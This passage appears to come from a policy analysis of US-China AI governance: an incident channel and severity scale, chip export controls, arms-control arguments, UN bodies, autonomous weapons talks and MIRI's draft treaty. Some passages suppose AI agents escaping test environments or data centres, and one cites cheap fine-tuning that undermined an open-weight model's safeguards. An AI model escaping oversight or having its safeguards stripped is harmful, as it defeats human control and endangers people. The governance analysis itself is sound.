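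In a hypothetical scheme, the two governments could sort incidents into three levels. At the lowest level, an agent behaves in a way that its developer didn't intend but does no harm outside the company, and the governments mention such cases when they next meet. At the middle level, an agent enters networks in the other country without permission, and the technical offices exchange messages within a day. At the highest level, an agent that nobody has stopped threatens hospitals, power supplies or nuclear command systems, and the presidents hear of it within the hour. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, but against a target in China, would start at the middle level and move to the highest if the agents kept spreading.

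A scale like this would reduce how many judgments officials have to make in a hurry. The other side could judge from one agreed number in the first message how quickly to alert its leaders. The scale would work only if the two governments classified similar events the same way. They could test this without revealing secrets by giving officials in both countries the same twenty imaginary incidents and comparing their answers. It would be better to learn from an exercise than from a real incident that American officials rated an escape from a test environment as trivial and Chinese officials rated it as grave.

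Yuyuan Tantan also argues for reporting on the grounds that governments can't learn how AI risks develop without a record of past cases. This is a good reason to include minor incidents. Its demand for consequences when a government fails to report is more difficult. A penalty might discourage governments from withholding reports, but it would also turn every late report into a dispute about blame, and neither government would want to ask the other for evidence. The rest of the scheme could start without a penalty.

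### What the agreements leave free

Nothing the two governments have announced limits how much compute a developer may use, how capable a model may become or how far AI may automate its own development. A company may release a model that has failed its safety tests, even with open weights. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would leave each country free to ignore the results. The incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, so it may contain an accident but can't prevent the first one. The understandings on nuclear and other military decisions concern how armed forces use AI, but neither prevents a country from building autonomous weapons or includes any means of verification. The two countries also continued to compete over chips throughout, and Washington tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

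Specialists quoted by VOA had not expected much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought the dialogue was useful for building confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic immediate goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks. These expectations are sensible for a dialogue that began in September, but discussing the risks does not by itself slow AI development.

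The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Unlike anything agreed so far, shared duties of this kind would require companies to act before an accident happened. Each government could enforce the duties on its own companies under its own laws, so a first version would not need foreign inspectors. Trump's "joint guardrails" could mean duties of this kind, or the phrase could just refer to the incident channel.

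## Why governments hold back

On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips abroad. Four days later, Trump promised that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, was also the main force behind the chip rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). The two policies are compatible if Washington only wants warnings of accidents, but they are harder to reconcile if the talks are supposed to lead to limits.

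### Keeping the lead

The country ahead in AI has little reason to stop, and its rivals won't promise to stay behind. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote before the May summit in Beijing, makes the fullest case for widening the American lead before seeking an agreement. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden.

McGuire accepts that the United States and China would both suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he thinks China worries more about falling behind. He estimates that it is eight months behind the United States, close enough to hope to catch up, so he expects it to reject any limit that would get in the way.

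He sees three ways to change this. Washington could relax its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps its promises. It could wait for a disaster to frighten Chinese leaders, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet ones. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls, which he thinks could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He prefers the third option, combined with talks that cover only safety, not chips. He expects that a China that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat and welcome even modest limits on it. He also expects China would comply, because it would believe the United States could use its superior AI to detect cheating.

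If McGuire is right that models double in capability every four months, an eight-month lead would make the leader's models four times as capable as the follower's, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable.

However, McGuire doesn't explain why the United States would accept limits at that point. China would want them most when it was furthest behind, but the United States would then have the least to fear from China. It would have to be motivated by fear of its own AI systems. A weaker China might also refuse to negotiate. In Ferguson's account of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up.

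Amodei wants to keep the lead but also to slow down. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he proposes a US law with speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming fully automatic. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, explains how the two aims fit together. If the technology is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can adopt them without losing its lead only if something slows China down too, and chip controls can do that without China's consent.

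The size of the lead therefore determines how long the United States could go slowly. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would be gone in 16 months and a 24-month lead in four years. (This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a lot by following American ones, they would slow down too.)

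Amodei's plan makes sense for the United States, but it gives China little reason to cooperate, since the controls would stay whatever China did. China could accept a common ceiling more easily than a freeze, because it could catch up to the ceiling, and then both countries would have to stop. But the United States would lose most of its lead, which is what McGuire and Amodei want to avoid.

### Fear of a trap

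Beijing has good reason to see American proposals as containment, because many Americans who want China to accept limits also say openly that they want to slow it down. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. This suspicion is a strong reason to reject limits that would bind China more tightly than the United States, but a weaker reason to reject equal limits, and it hardly applies to warnings of accidents. McGuire says that China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, though he thinks it mainly wants access to technology.

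Washington fears that China would sign a treaty and then cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group that also considers nuclear arms control a failure. They argue that US law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind, it would also gain from rules that slowed everyone else. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people.

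An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks and hearings in Congress, unlike a Chinese company acting on the Communist Party's orders. That difference is a reason for strict checks, but it rules out an agreement only if checking is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg think checking is nearly impossible, because inspectors cannot count or cap computing time, trained parameters, engineering talent or electricity.

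Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of keeping chips away from China requires much of the same information as checking an agreement would, because American officials have to know where the chips go and who uses them. They admit that this tracking works badly at present. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If officials got much better at tracing chips, inspectors could use the same methods to check an agreement. An agreement would still be harder to police, because inspectors would also have to find chips already inside China.

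McGuire thinks China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful limits, while Dodge and Hochberg say it strongly prefers international arms control because it intends to cheat. Both could be right if China favours only loose rules. Washington could test this by offering equal limits with intrusive inspections, which a government that planned to cheat would probably refuse. The offer would be credible only if Washington were ready to open its own data centres to inspectors.

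### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 it also banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether this covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips rented time on them in foreign data centres, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

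Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings. It also covers chips that a data centre already has. Operators that were already renting more than the limit to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

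The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would draw about 1 MW, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Enforcement will therefore depend on what data centre operators know about their customers and who owns them.

Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the user is an American company. Suppliers to American companies there must instead report each month what they shipped, to whom, and how powerful the chips are. These reports would give Washington part of the chip register that an international agreement would need, but China would not see them. The rule also abolished a Biden-era framework that the government had never enforced, including its controls on exporting models'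 trained parameters.

The rule took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. China's foreign ministry had already called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of press reports, quotes the Taiwanese scholar James Chen as saying that Beijing would rather keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next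 move unless it has to respond.

### The charge that Chinese companies copy American models

Americans who want tighter controls also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. McGuire calls this "distillation attacks" and considers it, along with chip smuggling, part of an aggressive Chinese campaign to steal American AI. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its models on the output of Western ones, although the Western companies prohibit this. They cite no source, and the claim comes from a part of their article that, according to a footnote, was largely the work of Claude, whose maker competes with DeepSeek.

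If the charge is true, it weakens the case for relying on chip controls. A company that copies a finished model needs far less computing power than the company that trained it, so chip controls may not stretch the American lead to 24 months. Copying also makes it harder to cooperate on safety tests, since both testing and distillation involve asking a model a large number of questions. American companies would be reluctant to give Chinese testers that kind of access. They could still safely share the test questions, or tell China that an agent had escaped, because neither would reveal much about how the model works.

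### Leverage or provocation

A government can bargain with chip controls only if it is willing to relax them. McGuire wants to keep chips out of the talks, and Amodei would coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In their plans, the controls weaken China, and Washington might eventually offer restraint in its own AI instead. Salib's proposal is closer to bargaining, because China could avoid trade pressure by agreeing to a mutual deal. According to Head Topics, Trump has suggested that he might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. He would be giving up some of the leverage without asking for anything on safety.

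Easing the controls may also be worth less to China than American negotiators expect. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, expects the rule to slow Chinese AI companies but calls it "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, since they now have the whole Chinese market. China's current five-year plan emphasises home-grown technology anyway. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, and domestic suppliers can't meet demand, though Paul Triolo thinks this could begin to change in 2027.

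Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. Under the more permissive policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington stops smuggling and foreign rentals, and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
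|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in every column. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance. If he is right, strict controls with fast Chinese growth should be compared with supervised rental with slow growth, and the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 either way. The strict policy would then give the United States only a few years of greater advantage, around 2027. Those years might be worth having for Amodei, who expects the most dangerous period to come soon, but they are worth much less to a government that wants lasting leverage.

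The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls do harm. It says that globally acceptable safety rules are impossible without China, and that US policy has blocked progress towards them. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed American companies were close to building human-level AI with Taiwanese-made chips. The essay notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

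Events since then don't fully support either side. Chip controls don't prevent all cooperation, since the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel while the controls were in force, and the presidents still met after Washington tightened them. But four years of controls haven't led China to offer limits on AI development either. McGuire can reply that his policy hasn't been properly tried because Washington left too many loopholes. However, the dispute over chips took up much of the 2024 meeting in Geneva, and it may do so again if all he achieves is keeping the subject off the official agenda.

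### Companies with something to sell

The companies that build frontier models know more about them than governments do, and make money by improving them. Even a company that takes the danger seriously may conclude that it has to stay ahead. Amodei hopes to raise standards across the industry by example, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

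Companies tend to recommend China policies that suit their business. Huang opposed tighter controls while Nvidia stood to earn money from Chinese customers. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants democracies to keep their lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But Anthropic's position has presumably also cost it some sales, because in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

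Companies can also influence how officials enforce the rules. The Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, for supplying American chips to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted its Bureau of Industry and Security. Huang resigned in November after reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive, and the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist later that month. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

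Still, governments can overrule companies when they want to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release, according to Dodge and Hochberg. They found the letter very vague, and it was unclear whether the controls covered the models themselves or only their use. Washington evidently could stop a release but had no clear rule for when to do so. The law Amodei proposes would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, which would give officials some of the knowledge they need to write such a rule.

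### Domestic politics

American politicians of both parties want tough chip controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule and said the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had done too little to keep chips from China. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports her criticism and quotes a Shanghai academic who blames the rule on domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. The academic is partly right, since Bessent had publicly complained about delays at the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick.

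A president who offered China chips in return for limits on AI would therefore face opposition from both parties. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and Rhodium Group reports that their leaders read the victory partly as a rebuke to the technology lobby, amid public anger about new data centres. This probably makes regulation of AI companies more likely, but the Democrats wouldn't necessarily welcome a deal with Beijing.

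Public support for caution may not extend to such a deal either. The poll released with the 2025 open letter against superintelligence suggests that many voters would accept slower progress, but they might object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres or to giving up the American lead. Pollsters would have to mention those concessions to measure support for a binding agreement.

China's leaders also have domestic interests to consider, even though they don't have to win elections. American export controls help Chinese chipmakers but hurt Chinese AI developers, so a deal that traded limits on AI for American chips would hurt an industry the government wants to build up. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, according to Head Topics. If so, Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that an American promise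 would last after he leaves office.

### Obstacles to a channel and obstacles to limits

Most of these obstacles stand in the way of binding limits and have little effect on an incident channel:

| Obstacle | Effect on an incident channel | Effect on binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| The American wish to keep a lead | Little, because a warning slows nobody down | Blocks them unless Washington fears its own systems more than China's |
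| China's refusal to stay second | Little | Blocks a freeze, but perhaps not a common ceiling |
| Fear of cheating | Some governments may conceal accidents, but they gain little by it | Blocks them without strong checks |
| The dispute over chips | May interrupt talks or discourage reports | Blocks them if China demands chips and Washington refuses |
| Company secrecy | Blocks it if companies don't tell their governments | Makes limits hard to write and enforce |
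| Domestic politics | Little, because presidents can set up a channel themselves | May block them in Congress |

Company secrecy is the most serious obstacle to the channel, though each government can deal with it by requiring its own companies to report. The dispute over chips could cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a Chinese company is secretly renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia from an unlicensed operator, and one of the company's AI agents escapes from the data centre. If Beijing warned Washington, it would also expose a breach of the November rule. The operator could lose its supply of American chips, and the Chinese company its computing power, so both would have a reason not to report the escape.

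Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce its chip rules, much as aviation regulators often waive penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. Some members of Congress would object that this let smugglers escape punishment. But the promise could still let officials pursue the same operator with evidence from other sources. Without the promise, they might not hear about the escaped agent until it reached an American network.

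## Rules and institutions open to all countries

The data centre in that example is in Malaysia, whose government is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China. Malaysian police could enter the building and switch off the chips, while American and Chinese officials could only ask them to. An agreement on AI may therefore need to include countries that have no frontier developers. It is less clear whether they should join at the start or after the two leading powers have settled the terms.

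### Two powers first or everyone at once

The main argument for starting with two countries is that AI development is concentrated in them. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These estimates are from a UN scientific panel's first report, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026). Two governments can also act faster than two hundred. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI and announced an incident channel in September, whereas UN members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without adopting a rule. This comparison favours the two powers, though, because setting up a channel requires much less of a state than accepting a ban on weapons.

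However, several arguments support wider membership, each for a different set of countries. The broadest is that every country has a stake in the agreement because an engineered virus or an escaped AI system could hurt people anywhere. But an agreement could protect countries that never signed it.

The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines are harder to leave out. If inspectors are going to track each new processor from the factory, the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands have to make TSMC and ASML keep the records. Running the system through the UN would be difficult because Taiwan isn't a member and Beijing would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI agreement might use a similar formula.

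Rules on AI need to involve nearly everyone because of open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. Anyone able to retrain a downloaded model can do this. An agreement between the United States and China could stop most new releases, but it could not recall the copies already in other countries.

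Such a pact would also burden countries that had no say in it. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer AI chips. For many of the others, Gomes argues, open-weight models are one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. He expects restrictions without a substitute to drive users to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. As evidence, he cites a network that evaded export controls and smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before US authorities broke it up. The case shows how hard a rule is to enforce where local officials have no reason to help, but smugglers work for profit, so it doesn't prove that excluded governments would behave the same way.

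Legitimacy has practical as well as moral value. In a 2026 release on EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, the UN complained that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences had the least say. Fu Ying made a similar complaint about Kissinger's book. A government that had no part in writing the rules may still obey them, but it will probably want something in return, as the non-nuclear states did when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

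A pact between two powers could come first and later be extended to all countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On these figures, a two-power pact would be a worthwhile start, but its members would have about two years to bring in the rest of the world.

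### What the UN and the summits can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, both limited to non-military AI. The UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

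The panel can publish findings but can't make rules. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, but that they are inconsistent and hardly anyone has tested whether they work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes António Guterres as saying at the launch that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". Kissinger thought governments should act together before they understood AI, and the panel is closer to his view than to Guterres's, since it warned that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

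The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government an equal seat, but it has no power to bind anyone. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring AI and the skills to use it, while most other groups put safety first. Getting a hundred governments to sign a safety agreement would probably require offering them computing power and training.

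In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) doubts that the UN's way of providing such help will make poorer countries less dependent. He points out that the panel worries about a few companies and countries controlling AI, yet recommends spreading AI quickly to countries that would have to rely on those companies for infrastructure and expertise. He also thinks the panel makes political choices when it advises on how to build AI capacity, whatever its mandate says. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the panel's scientific findings on safety, which governments could use even if they rejected its advice on development.

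A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans for their frontier models. China didn't join the ministers' statement there. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which contained only voluntary measures. By then the summits' focus had shifted from catastrophic risk towards investment and access. The summits have no inspectors, so a government that signs a declaration and later ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

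China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, saying it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Xi presented the organization more as a way to spread AI's benefits than as a way to restrain AI. That would appeal to the governments that put capacity-building first, but it would do little to curb frontier development.

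### Trump's speech in Shenzhen

Trump skipped the 2025 APEC summit but attended the next one, in Shenzhen. On 19 November 2026 he told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and said the United States wouldn't allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that governments had to manage carefully, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he called for cooperation on superintelligence when he met Xi. The ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

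Trump's two positions conflict less than they appear to. He seems willing to bargain with particular governments, but not to accept a body in which other countries could outvote the United States. He is also willing to work with groups that the United States leads. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which both matter more to the supply of advanced chips than most of the countries on it.

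After the Washington summit in September, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the UN should have the central role in a fairer system, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has good reason to prefer the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and the United States can be outvoted with only Paraguay on its side. But Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and China has a veto in the Security Council, whose decisions can. Its support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own AI.

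### Voluntary rules for armed forces

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use. China didn't endorse the guidelines from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

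The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. Nearly sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia haven't. These countries promise, among other things, to test their systems properly and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. It may help allied armies develop similar habits, but it can't reassure the United States and China about each other's weapons.

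### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

The UN talks on *autonomous weapons* came closer to producing law. Once a person switches on such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This is close to Kissinger's worry about a weapon that finds a "better" match for its orders than the commander had in mind. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, but AI can make one harder to predict.

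The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last banned a new kind of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995.

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Brazil, on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria, on behalf of the African countries, called for binding rules. In early October the United States proposed instead to spend five years on a non-binding text. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution asking for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia,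 Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it and that nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's seventh review conference. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States repeated its five-year proposal. Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on a rule book. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

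A group of government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Nakamitsu is right that a binding treaty is still possible, but the experts will report to the same 128 parties, and Russia and the United States can refuse a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

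According to a Romanian summary, Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. The American delegation also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. This gives some support to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, though both come from the American side. It also shows that an understanding can fall well short of a law, since the United States was willing to mention the principle in Geneva but hesitated to be legally bound by it.

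China's position is more ambiguous. It abstained in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol in Geneva or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. China says it favours a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured", and it risks little by saying so while Russia and the United States block one.

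When 128 countries met in Geneva, the main opponents of a ban were large military powers. A smaller meeting of those powers would have found it no easier to agree on one. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that criminal groups and even individuals can buy or build some autonomous weapons, so an agreement between the United States and China wouldn't be enough.

The majority could leave the convention and write its own treaty, as other groups of countries did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Most countries still gave up landmines, but members may leave if a dangerous neighbour hasn't joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to withdraw from the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia.

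### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for a binding agreement on frontier AI. They think developers don't know how to make superintelligence safe and are not on course to learn in time. They want governments to stop its development until developers know how to make it safe, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The agreement's main provisions are as follows.

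The United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council, which can add other states that have power over AI development. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and checks. The coalition aims to include every country but keeps the council small so that the council can change the rules quickly.

The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but can do smaller runs freely. These limits are very low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply only at 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same computation.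 The members can change the limits later.

Governments would find existing AI chips, gather them in supervised data centres and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside these centres, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At first, inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips and check whether the chips are running permitted models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits. The United States and China may also use their own intelligence services to check on each other and everyone else, so neither has to rely on the technical body's findings.

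**Research.** States prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade the checks. Inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

**Violators and outsiders.** Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the means to make them, to countries that stay out. They could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If a project still threatened to produce superintelligence, they would disrupt it.

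The limits on training and on chips work together. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, an unsupervised cluster of 16 chips would reach 10²² in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore do some training that requires approval without anyone noticing, but could hardly complete a forbidden run without also breaking the limits on chips.

The low limit on training also makes universal membership so important. At the 2025 price, the 145,000 H100s in that example would cost about $4.5 billion, which few countries could afford. To finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 100 days, a developer needs only 290 of them, which would cost about $9 million. Almost any government could afford that, and so could many universities and criminal groups. The chips would fit in three shipping containers and be invisible to satellites, so the coalition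 would need help from police and customs officers in every country where somebody might hide them. Governments that set a higher limit could manage with far fewer members, but they would accept a greater risk that a permitted model might cause harm.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that gradual testing can manage it, has little reason to accept the treaty. The researchers also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, and they propose stages by which governments could work up to it. The early stages have a better chance of being adopted than the ban,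 because locating the chips would also be useful for a looser agreement.

### Red lines and an agency for AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to choose particular AI dangers and ban them. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, before she became co-chair of the scientific panel. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They wanted an international agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. They suggested bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without human permission, among other things. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list of bans, although the Lima statement covers part of the suggested ban on nuclear weapons control for two countries.

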